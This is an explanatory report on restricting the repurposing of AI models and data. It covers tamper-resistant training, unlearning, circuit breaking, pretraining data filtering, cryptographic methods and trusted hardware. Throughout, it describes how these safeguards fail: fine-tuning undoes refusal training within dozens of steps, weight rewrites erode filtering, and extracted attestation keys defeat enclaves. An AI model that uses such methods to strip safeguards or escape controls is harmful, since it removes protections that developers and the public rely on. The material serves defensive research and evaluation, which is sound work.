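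### SOPHON, step by step

SOPHON applies a similar idea to image models. Its attacker has the published weights and some examples of the forbidden task, may know about the protection, and can choose any method of fine-tuning. The developer has other examples of the same task. Deng and colleagues look for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

−E[L(φ(f_θ))] on the forbidden task + μ · E[L(f_θ)] on the permitted task

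Here f_θ is the model, L is its error, φ is the attacker's fine-tuning, and E is the average over many examples and, in the first term, also over many ways of fine-tuning. The first term has a minus sign because the developer wants a large error after fine-tuning. The second term keeps the error on the permitted task small, and μ sets how much this term counts.

Nobody can calculate the first term directly, because fine-tuning is itself a long series of calculations. SOPHON estimates it by rehearsing the attack:

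1. The program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden task for 50 rounds, using settings that an attacker might choose.
2. It measures the copy's error after each round and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do worse.
3. It trains the original on the permitted task again, to repair any damage.

The program repeats this 800 times. The usual measure of error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, is meant for reducing errors. Using it to increase them would make training unstable, because its push on the model's score for the right answer grows as the model gets worse, from a strength of 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.9 when p is 0.1. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), whose push weakens from 0.9 to 0.1 over the same range, so the training settles down as the model gets worse.

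In the main test, the permitted task was to sort photographs from a collection called ImageNette into ten simple categories. The forbidden task was to do the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. The table's last column shows accuracy after 5,000 steps of training all the weights on the forbidden task.

| Starting point | Permitted task | Forbidden task, before fine-tuning | Forbidden task, after fine-tuning |
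|---|---|---|---|
| New network, trained from scratch | – | – | 62.7% |
| Original model | 99.6% | 9.3% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 10.3% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% |

By this measure SOPHON did more than it needed to, because the attacker would have done much better with a new network. Deng and colleagues also varied the attacker's methods and settings, and tried other kinds of network. The worst result among these networks was 18.0%. In a further test, they restricted a model that generates small pictures from generating faces. After the same amount of fine-tuning, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

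These figures come from the developers' own attacks, which were much like those used in SOPHON's training. Deng and colleagues describe the resulting weights as a trap that ordinary fine-tuning has trouble escaping. They did not prove that every other method would have as much trouble.

### A task is not a purpose

One version of SOPHON can block a model from learning one task while still letting it learn others from the same inputs. For example, a developer could try to stop a face model from learning to classify people by race but let it learn other things from the same photographs. Another version blocks every classification of such photographs.

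This restriction is more targeted than a lock on the whole model, but the developer has to name the forbidden task in advance and collect examples of it. It cannot block a use that nobody foresaw. It also cannot block a use that needs only the permitted task, such as the insurer's use of the hospital's voice model, or the retailer's use of its hiring tool on existing staff if the tool works well enough without adaptation.

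These methods are therefore useful mainly when the second use needs an ability that the first does not. This is sometimes true of general-purpose models, which can do many things that a particular customer does not need.

### Abilities that only some users can switch on

A developer may want to make an ability available to only some users. In one family of designs, a secret key unlocks the full version of a model. GRAM, a method that Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed with the AI company Anthropic, could serve a similar purpose. It is described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

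GRAM directs what a language model learns about certain dangerous subjects into separate modules during training. Switching off a module is meant to leave a model that resembles one trained without that subject. The cross-posted version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives evidence that this works in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Developers could then train one model instead of training several that each leave out a different subject.

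Who benefits depends on who holds the modules. A developer that publishes the model without a module keeps control of that module, but an operator who has the complete file can turn a disabled module back on.

Anthropic calls this early research and has not used it in its own products. The experiments measured how well the model predicts the next piece of text and did not test it on practical tasks. Some knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate it.

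### Restrictions added after training

Most work on restricting language models starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Unlearning is further training that tries to suppress that knowledge. Tamper-resistant training tries to make such a restriction survive fine-tuning, in some cases by simulating attacks during training, as SOPHON does. Circuit breaking, a well-known method, works on the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It keeps this activity the same for harmless text and pushes it in an unrelated direction for harmful text, so that the model stops answering coherently.

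Developers often report that these defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers' tests have produced less favourable results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) find in their survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that attackers have consistently undone the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. The most resistant methods have lasted up to several hundred steps in outside tests. The few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

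The attacker in these tests has the weights and fine-tunes the model on suitable text using an ordinary method. The model then shows the behaviour its developer had suppressed. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far less than training a language model from scratch.

These tests concern language models and other methods, so they do not directly refute SOPHON's results, but they show how far a defence can fall short of its developers' own tests. The first tests of PolyProtect fell short in the same way.

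Fine-tuning a model to restrict its use probably hides an ability without removing it. Research from 2023 described fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities that remain in the model, so a little more training can bring them back. Even harmless fine-tuning can do this, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove a restriction without intending to or noticing.

According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before release and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release. Bengio and colleagues consider how well these defences work in practice an important gap in the evidence. Mistakes are permanent because developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

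### Leaving the knowledge out

If hidden knowledge is easy to bring back, never teaching it to the model may be better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents related to biological weapons from language models' training text.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two words from a list, and a small neural network then selects which flagged documents to remove. The second stage keeps much ordinary biology from being removed. They also tried a stricter version that removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the collection. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

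O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some were trained on filtered text and one on all of the text. They used a public multiple-choice test to measure what the models knew about related biology. The scores are only a rough indicator of danger, since the questions cover background knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. A model can also get 46% correct by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model is never shown the four options together.

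On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their results in other subjects did not suffer.

O'Brien and colleagues next simulated an attacker who has the weights and a collection of scientific papers on the missing subject by fine-tuning the models on these papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking and similar defences. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not bring back any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

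This is the best published result for a restriction in a language model's weights, but it falls well short of the original aim. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The experiment shows that the filtered models withstand an attack of that size, but it cannot show that adapting them costs nearly as much as training a new model.

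The attacker may not need to retrain the model either. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the question, the filtered models used it well. Circuit breaking helped against this, because it also disrupts how a model processes what it reads. Combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

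O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the subject, hoping this would be harder to undo than ignorance. It gave no clear advantage over filtering, and it often improved the filtered models' test results. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

A model can use documents on a subject that was left out of its weights. The provider of a hosted model could therefore leave a subject out and give approved users a database on it, which the provider can withdraw later. Published weights offer no such control, since anyone can supply the documents.

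Other filtering experiments have had mixed results. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and preserved useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. They think it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can separate abilities as close as attacking and defending a computer network.

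The same problem limits filtering training data to restrict a model's purpose. A developer can leave virology out of a model for office work because office work doesn't require it, but a personnel assistant that knew nothing about performance reviews would not be useful.

### Why missing information is no guarantee

One argument for filtering is that users cannot reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The claim is literally true, but users can still teach the model the capability, so the protection that filtering offers depends on how long this takes.

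In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued that missing information alone cannot show how well a model resists tampering. They consider a certificate, a guarantee that an attacker will need at least a certain number of training steps. This certificate may depend only on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. If a developer removes a set of harmful documents before training, and nothing else in the training depends on them, the mutual information between those documents and the weights is zero. Perfect unlearning would instead bring to zero the mutual information between the model's internal representation of a question and the forbidden answer.

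A very small model is enough to show the problem. It has two weights, a and b, and its output is

a × b × x

where the input x is either 1 or −1. The forbidden task is to return x, so the attacker needs a × b to equal 1. The developer releases the model with a × b equal to 0. Its output is then always 0 and reveals nothing about x.

The developer can do this in several ways. Two of them are a = 0 with b = 1, and a = 0 with b = 0. At each training step, in the simplest form of training with a step size of 1, the weights change by these amounts:

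change in a = (1 − ab) × b

change in b = (1 − ab) × a

In the first case, a rises from 0 to 1 and b stays at 1, so the model performs the forbidden task perfectly after a single step. In the second case, both changes are 0, so the model never learns by this method. The two released models give identical outputs, and neither contains any information about the task. A certificate based only on information must hold for both, so it can never guarantee that learning the task will take more than one step.

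In a large model, many different sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both make 6, but some can be trained faster than others. An attacker who can convert one set into another with little compute can choose a fast one. A guarantee that retraining will be slow therefore has to hold for the fastest version the attacker can reach, whichever version the developer published.

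Harmful behavior can also become slower to restore while the weights keep the same information about it. Rosati and colleagues describe a model trained on one harmful example early on and many harmless ones afterwards. The later examples shrink the effect of the harmful one almost to nothing, but it can still be identified from the final weight. An attacker needs longer to restore its effect than if it had come last in training. Experiments with a small language model on two harmless tasks showed a similar trend.

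Another experiment used a very small BERT model and an ordinary classification task. After unlearning the task, the model needed about 250 training steps to recover it. A version that had never learned the task needed only about 75, and a network with random weights needed more than 1,000. The comparison is not exact, because the version that had never learned the task was somewhat worse at other things. Still, it suggests why leaving a task out of training does not make an attacker start from scratch, since a model that has learned language in general already has most of what it needs to learn another language task.

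### How far the argument reaches

The mathematics is convincing, but it rules out only one kind of guarantee. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker down. But they show that nobody can infer this slowdown from the missing information alone, and that proving it would require assumptions about how the model responds to training.

Rosati and colleagues go further, concluding from an experiment on O'Brien and colleagues' models that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one allows for attackers who can rewrite a model's weights without changing its outputs. In the experiment, the attacker rewrites the weights in this way and then trains the model on part of the biology test. After the rewriting, the filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the published unfiltered model. A different rewriting of the unfiltered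 model made it learn more slowly than the published filtered one.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Rosati and colleagues trained for only about 300 steps, compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000, and repeated the training only three times. On questions not used in training, rewriting closed more than half of the gap between the models, but the filtered model still did somewhat worse. Training on test questions also differs from learning a subject from scientific papers, and some of the improvement may come from learning how this test works, which was the weakness O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove.

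The argument also covers only the number of training steps, not the amount of data an attacker needs. In the example with two weights, the attacker has only one small fact to teach. Teaching a whole field of knowledge takes many documents, and someone has to find them, even if rewriting the weights may help the model learn from them faster. Filtering therefore probably still hinders an attacker who lacks good material. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how serious an obstacle this is, and it may be a small one for subjects with a large published literature.

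The test weakens the case for treating 10,000 steps as a property of the filtered model. The 10,000-step figure applies to one model, in the form O'Brien and colleagues published, against the attacks they tried. An easy change to the model that leaves every output the same can alter such a result, so future tests will have to include such changes.

### Whom the cost would stop

These methods can make repurposing harder for particular kinds of attacker. SOPHON can hinder someone who fine-tunes an image model in one of the ways SOPHON's developers tested. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training can hinder someone who gives up after at most several hundred fine-tuning steps. The case is strongest for filtering, which can hinder someone who has little patience and no good collection of relevant documents. Encrypting weights or binding them to hardware is instead meant to keep the holder from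 changing them at all.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might hold a model's weights into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a whole model. The best-equipped group has expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer.

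Almost any restriction in a model's weights would stop an ordinary user acting alone. But once the weights are published, one professional team can remove the restriction and release a version that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Websites that host models can take these versions down, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies on private machines.

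A skilled developer can run several hundred steps on a small model. The largest open-weight models are harder to modify because even running them takes a lot of expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to do it. This obstacle comes from the model's size, so it would exist without any restriction, and it shrinks as hardware gets cheaper.

Some developers therefore delay publishing the weights instead of relying on restrictions built into them. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners test the model in a controlled setting, then widened access, and published the weights last. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but Z.AI lost control of the model once it published the weights.

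An operator with a private copy of a model cannot count on a stranger to remove the restriction, because nobody else may ever see that copy. But the operator often has data for the second use, which strangers lack. An insurer has recordings of its callers and a history of their claims, and a personnel department has years of performance reviews. A restriction that works by making examples scarce is weakest against an organisation that collects them as part of its normal business.

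The restriction may still help against gradual drift in how a model is used. If staff need a training project to repurpose the model, rather than a change on a settings page, someone has to approve the budget and put the new purpose in writing. That gives a lawyer or a works council a chance to object. The restriction would not delay a new government that has taken over a ministry's servers, records and technical staff, because that government can approve the project itself.

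## What can cryptography guarantee about how a model is used?

Ordinary encryption protects stored and transmitted data, but a program usually has to decrypt the data before using it. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2023) describes techniques that also protect data while it is in use. One aim the paper lists is to guarantee that shared data is used only for its intended purposes.

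Most cryptographic techniques either keep data secret from the owner of the computer that processes it or prove that a stated calculation produced a given result. Neither guarantee prevents repurposing by itself, because an unwanted calculation can be both secret and correct. Limiting data to one purpose requires restricting whoever holds the data to computing a single function of it.

### Computing on data that nobody holds

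Secure multiparty computation provides secrecy by dividing data among several parties. Suppose a patient's phone has to send the number 7 to two servers. It picks a random number, say 19, for one server and sends −12 to the other. The two shares add up to 7, but neither reveals anything alone. (Real systems let the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that a share gives no hint of the secret's size.)

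To add two secret numbers, each server simply adds its own shares. Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the servers have shares of the patient's number, x = 7, and of a model's secret weight, y = 5:

1. The servers obtain shares of two random numbers, a = 3 and b = 11, and of their product, c = 33. Neither server knows these numbers.
2. They exchange enough information to learn the differences d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = −6. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random.
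3. Each server uses its shares to compute its part of c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

The parts add up to 33 + 44 − 18 − 24 = 35, which is 7 × 5. The servers can run a whole neural network this way and combine their shares only for the final output. Researchers have applied the method to language models, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that it adds significant overhead, much of it from communication between the parties.

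This lets either server block a computation it did not agree to by refusing to take part. But if both servers agree, they can compute something else or put the data back together. A company that runs both servers can do this alone, as it could in IDFace, the two-server face search that uses homomorphic encryption.

### Proving which model answered

Someone who sends a question to a hosted model cannot tell whether the provider has replaced the model or changed its hidden instructions. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show which model produced an answer without revealing the weights:

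1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights.
2. It runs the model and records the intermediate results.
3. It expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, which hold only if every step was correct.
4. The verifier checks the equations at random points.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false equation has less than a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing a check. In practice, the points come from a hash function, so the provider can produce the proof without waiting for the verifier.

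These proofs have recently become much faster to produce. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for AI governance, found that none of four vendors offered them and that their cost ruled out commercial use with leading models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with academic and industry partners. It was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second, so it takes about nine seconds for the same number.

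The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from the same month, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). The FlashProve costs come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The costs are not directly comparable because each system was measured differently.

| System | Reported cost | Hides the weights? | What a valid proof leaves open |
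|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal use | Yes | Random choice of words, and whether the provider cut the reply short |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the time its own engine needs for the same tokens | No | How far the proved model differs from the original |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof for a very small model | Designed to | Up to just under half of the computation |

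Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference rounds numbers differently on different machines. In one test, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran. Its default setting would let a provider skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. If the limit on skipped computation is lowered to 10%, proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

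Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that its proofs would give away secret weights after about 20,000 replies.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an auditor could use proofs of this kind to check whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested. FlashProve-Next's fingerprint also covers the hidden instructions, so a provider that rewrote them for a new purpose would have to publish a new fingerprint or fail the check.

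But the proof would still be valid if personnel staff pasted performance reviews into an assistant that their company had bought for writing letters, because the model and its instructions would be the same. An operator with the weights can also run them without producing proofs. Constantin mentions that regulators could use FlashProve to check whether a provider's chips serve approved models. They would also need to know that the proofs account for everything the chips do.

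### A key for one function

Functional encryption comes closest to a technical form of purpose limitation. An authority creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a master key, which it keeps and can use to derive function keys. Each function key lets its holder learn the result of one function of an encrypted record, but nothing else about the record.

A simplified version, safe for only one record, shows how this works. Suppose a patient's record contains the numbers 4, 7 and 2. The authority picks three random numbers, 31, 58 and 12, as its master key, and adds them to the record. The operator receives 35, 65 and 14. Its permitted function is a risk score:

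2 × first number + 1 × second number + 3 × third number

The authority applies the same formula to its random numbers and gives the operator the result, 62 + 58 + 36 = 156, as the function key. The operator applies the formula to the encrypted record, which gives 70 + 65 + 42 = 177, and subtracts the key to get 21, the correct score for the original record. The operator learns the score but none of the three original numbers.

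The authority can just as easily issue a key for another function. For the function that returns only the first number, the key is 31, and 35 − 31 gives the first number, 4. Full-scale schemes also give this power to whoever holds the master key. An operator that keeps the master key, or a successor that seizes it, can therefore repurpose all the operator's encrypted records.

People can also combine several permitted functions into an unwanted one. Three suitably different scores give three equations for the three original numbers, which is enough to solve for all of them. Before issuing a new key, the authority therefore has to consider every key it has already issued and whether the keyholders might cooperate.

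In the earlier example of a hospital with voice recordings, functional encryption would prevent an insurer from training its own model on the encrypted recordings unless it had a key for that purpose. A key for the depression score would give the insurer only the scores, though these may be all it wants. The protection also depends on the hospital deleting the original recordings after encrypting them.

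Practical schemes handle weighted sums and some slightly more complicated formulas. A modern neural network has many layers of calculations that are not simple sums, and no efficient scheme can handle all of them.

### Programs that hide how they work

An operator that holds a model's weights can remove any check the developer put in front of them. Program obfuscation is meant to prevent this by making a program's code unintelligible without changing its answers. Ideally, having the obfuscated code would be no more useful than querying the program on someone else's computer. A developer could then build a permission check into a model and give the operator the whole file.

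Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two programs that share two long random passwords:

- The lock returns the second password if its input is the first password, and otherwise returns 0.
- The tester takes another program as its input and runs it on the first password. It returns 1 if the result is the second password, and otherwise returns 0.

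Someone who can only send questions to the lock will practically never guess the first password, so the lock looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has the lock's code can give it to the tester, which returns 1. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled lock still has to behave like the original. The code therefore reveals more than the lock's answers do. Barak and colleagues combined the lock and the tester into a single program that no method can obfuscate in the ideal sense.

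The theorem rules out a universal method, but it leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular classifier, and it doesn't rule out a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This hides any detail that some equivalent program of that size would not reveal. A particular secret, such as a set of weights, isn't guaranteed to stay hidden, but cryptographers have shown how to use indistinguishability obfuscation to build functional encryption for any function that can be computed efficiently.

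In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct indistinguishability obfuscation from relatively well-studied assumptions. The technique remains far too slow for neural networks. Experimental implementations of obfuscation have handled only very small programs, so there is no meaningful overhead per token to compare with FlashProve's.

Even perfect obfuscation would not limit how often an operator uses a program. The operator can copy the file and, if the program counts its uses, restore an earlier copy. If the program answers only requests with a valid signature, whoever holds the signing key decides which requests it answers.

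### Data that only one model can read

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, propose a method that needs much less computation and alters the data instead of the model. To make what they call a non-transferable example, the owner changes a picture by adding noise that has little effect on one authorised model but disrupts others.

The first layer of a neural network usually multiplies its input by a table of weights. Suppose the input is a picture and the layer only adds two of its numbers. If the owner adds 50 to one number and subtracts 50 from the other, the sum stays the same. Another model might add the first number to twice the second, so its result would change by 50. For a real first layer, many changes to the picture leave the output the same, and the owner can calculate them from the layer's weights. Altering a picture this way takes about a tenth of a millisecond,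 while Wang and colleagues found that running their image models under homomorphic encryption took over 30 minutes per picture.

The table covers five image models tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Its last column shows the best result among the other four models.

| Authorised model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Best unauthorised model on altered pictures |
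|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9% | 71.7% | 12.9% |
| DeiT-B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| MambaVision-T | 82.4% | 81.0% | 5.8% |

The method also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. The authorised model's score hardly changed, while the unauthorised model's fell from 78.8% to 18.3%. The method was less effective on text, where an unauthorised model's score on a test of sentence similarity fell only from 87.5 to 63.5.

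The attacker in these tests has the altered pictures but not the authorised model's weights or the private settings used to alter the pictures. In the strongest test, the attacker could also train other models on altered pictures with the correct labels. These models did no better than guessing, but they trained for only three passes through the data, and a determined attacker could train for much longer.

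Wang and colleagues state that the method is not encryption. An attacker who estimates the authorised model's blind spots can remove some of the noise and may make the pictures partly usable again. Anyone can calculate those blind spots if the model's weights are public. Ordinary image compression can also reduce the authorised model's accuracy, which fell from 98.7% to 68.4% in one test.

The restriction controls which model can read the data, not what that model is used for. It could stop a company from running pictures scraped from the web through its own software. But Wang and colleagues assume the data owner and the authorised model's operator are on the same side. If that operator wants to use the model for another purpose, it already has the one model that can read the data, along with the weights needed to find the blind spots.

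### Splitting the key among institutions

With both functional encryption and signed requests, whoever holds the key can permit a new use. One remedy is to split the key among several institutions, such as a hospital, a patients' association, a university, a court and a data protection authority.

A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits the key among several holders. To make any three of five holders enough to recover it, a program picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder a different point on the parabola. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points leave every possible key equally likely.

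The holders should use threshold cryptography instead of putting the key together, because whoever receives the whole key could keep it. Each holder uses its own share to calculate part of the result, and anyone can combine the parts. Three holders can then approve a single request, or a key for one new function, without giving anyone the master key.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being captured, whether through hacking, bribery, pressure or a takeover, and these events are independent. The probability that an adversary captures at least three of the five is

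10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This is less than a tenth of the risk with a single holder. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a legal order that binds all five. The probability of misuse becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0086 ≈ 10.8%

This is slightly worse than the 10% risk of capture for a single holder without such an order. The figures are illustrative, but the effect is general because splitting a key does little to protect against an event that affects all the holders at once.

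Requiring more holders to agree does not solve this, and it makes legitimate access less reliable. The last column below assumes each holder also has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, perhaps because it has closed or lost its share.

| Holders who must agree | Misuse, independent capture only | Misuse, with a possible order binding all five | Legitimate access lost |
|---|---|---|---|
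| 1 of 5 | 41.0% | 46.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 17.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 10.0% | 41.0% |

Even if all five must agree, the risk of misuse stays at 10%, the chance of the common order, while legitimate users face a 41% chance of losing access.

Separate jurisdictions help more. If each holder is in a different country, and each country independently has a 10% chance of ordering its holder to cooperate, the risk with a three-of-five threshold falls to about 5%. That is about half the risk from a common order, but still well above 0.9%, because any of five governments might issue an order. The advantage disappears if three holders are in the same country. It also shrinks if governments help enforce each other's orders, or if one company controls several holders.

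The strongest option is for an authority to issue a key for one function and then destroy the master key, so that a later government cannot make it issue another. It is hard to prove that nobody kept a copy of the master key, but splitting it makes this easier if the holders generated it jointly and it never existed in one place. Once any three of the five holders have really deleted their shares, the other two cannot rebuild it, even under orders.

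Destroying the master key also prevents changes that almost everyone would support. The hospital could not correct a mistake in the permitted function, or let researchers look for signs of a newly discovered disease in old recordings. An authority might keep the key for a trial period and destroy it once the function works, but the records could still be repurposed until then. Destroying the key protects only the records encrypted under it. A new owner of the hospital could store new patients' recordings without encryption.

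## Can secure hardware hold the restriction when the operator owns the machine?

Functional encryption would limit an operator to one permitted function, but no efficient scheme can handle a modern neural network. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor, is meant to achieve a similar result with much less computing. It is designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

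### How a processor could enforce a purpose

Suppose the university hospital from the earlier example licenses its voice model to a chain of clinics, which run it on their own servers. The hospital encrypts the weights and keeps the key. It also writes a program that accepts only recordings a psychiatrist has signed with a personal smart card. The restriction would then work like this:

1. A clinic starts the program inside the TEE of its server.
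2. The processor calculates a hash of the program, which changes if anyone alters the program, and signs a report containing that hash. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The hospital checks that the signature comes from a genuine, updated chip and that the hash is on its list of approved programs.
4. If both checks succeed, the hospital sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
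5. The program decrypts the weights there, and the clinic's administrators can see only encrypted memory.

If an insurer buys the clinics and removes the signature check, the hash changes and the hospital withholds the key. The insurer could still pay a psychiatrist to sign recordings of insurance applicants, because the program cannot detect why someone wants a diagnosis.

### Who signs, and who can change the list

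The signature on an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. Each Intel server has a key that authenticates its attestations, and Intel certifies this key through its own online service. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that the manufacturer knows either a chip's signing key or the secret behind it. A manufacturer, or a government that can compel one, could therefore in principle vouch for an unprotected machine.

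Whoever checks the attestation controls the list of approved programs. Intel provides a tool that drafts an acceptance policy, which the checking party can edit. In the example, the hospital checks the attestation, so a clinic can't approve a new program. If the clinics checked their own machines, their new owner could approve any program.

The hospital can't freeze the list, because programs need security updates and every update has a new hash. Whoever can approve an update can also approve a version with a different purpose. The hospital could share this power among several institutions, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as splitting a key. Removing a program from the list doesn't stop copies that are already running, unless they have to request the key again at intervals.

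### TEE.fail

All this assumes that the owner of a processor can't extract the secrets it holds. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that current server processors don't reliably prevent this. Their attacker has physical access to the server, controls its operating system and uses a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. They built the device for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000.

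Researchers attacked fully updated Intel machines and extracted the keys used to authenticate attestations. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Two similar attacks from the previous month, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

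The Intel keys matter most for purpose limitation. An attacker who has one can sign a report that an approved program is running in a TEE when it is running without any protection. In the clinic example, the hospital would receive a report of an approved program on a genuine chip and send the decryption key. The clinics' new owner could then decrypt the weights and copy or fine-tune them.

Many AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's protection for these depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine. This let them run GPU workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's check, without breaking the GPU's own security.

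One compromised machine can also expose many others. Secret Network, a blockchain system for confidential transactions, gave all its validating machines the same master key, stored inside TEEs. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the whole network. A provider that sends the same weights to a hundred operators faces a similar risk, because an attacker needs to break only one of their machines.

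The weakness comes from a compromise in the design of server chips. Intel's earlier consumer chips encrypted the same data differently each time, but protected only up to 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, server chips use a simpler method that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which creates patterns that reveal information. Intel has indicated that an update can't change this in existing chips.

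### Attacks outside the stated scope

Intel replied in a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

This position is defensible for many customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may worry mainly about hackers and other tenants, and rely on the company's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection is strongest for customers who use a TEE because they don't want to trust the cloud company, which always has physical access.

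Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks leaves out the most important adversary for purpose limitation. An operator that owns its server can lawfully open it, work on it for months and try again after a failure. Whoever buys or seizes the server can do the same. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers also named law enforcement as a possible attacker.

### What changed in 2026

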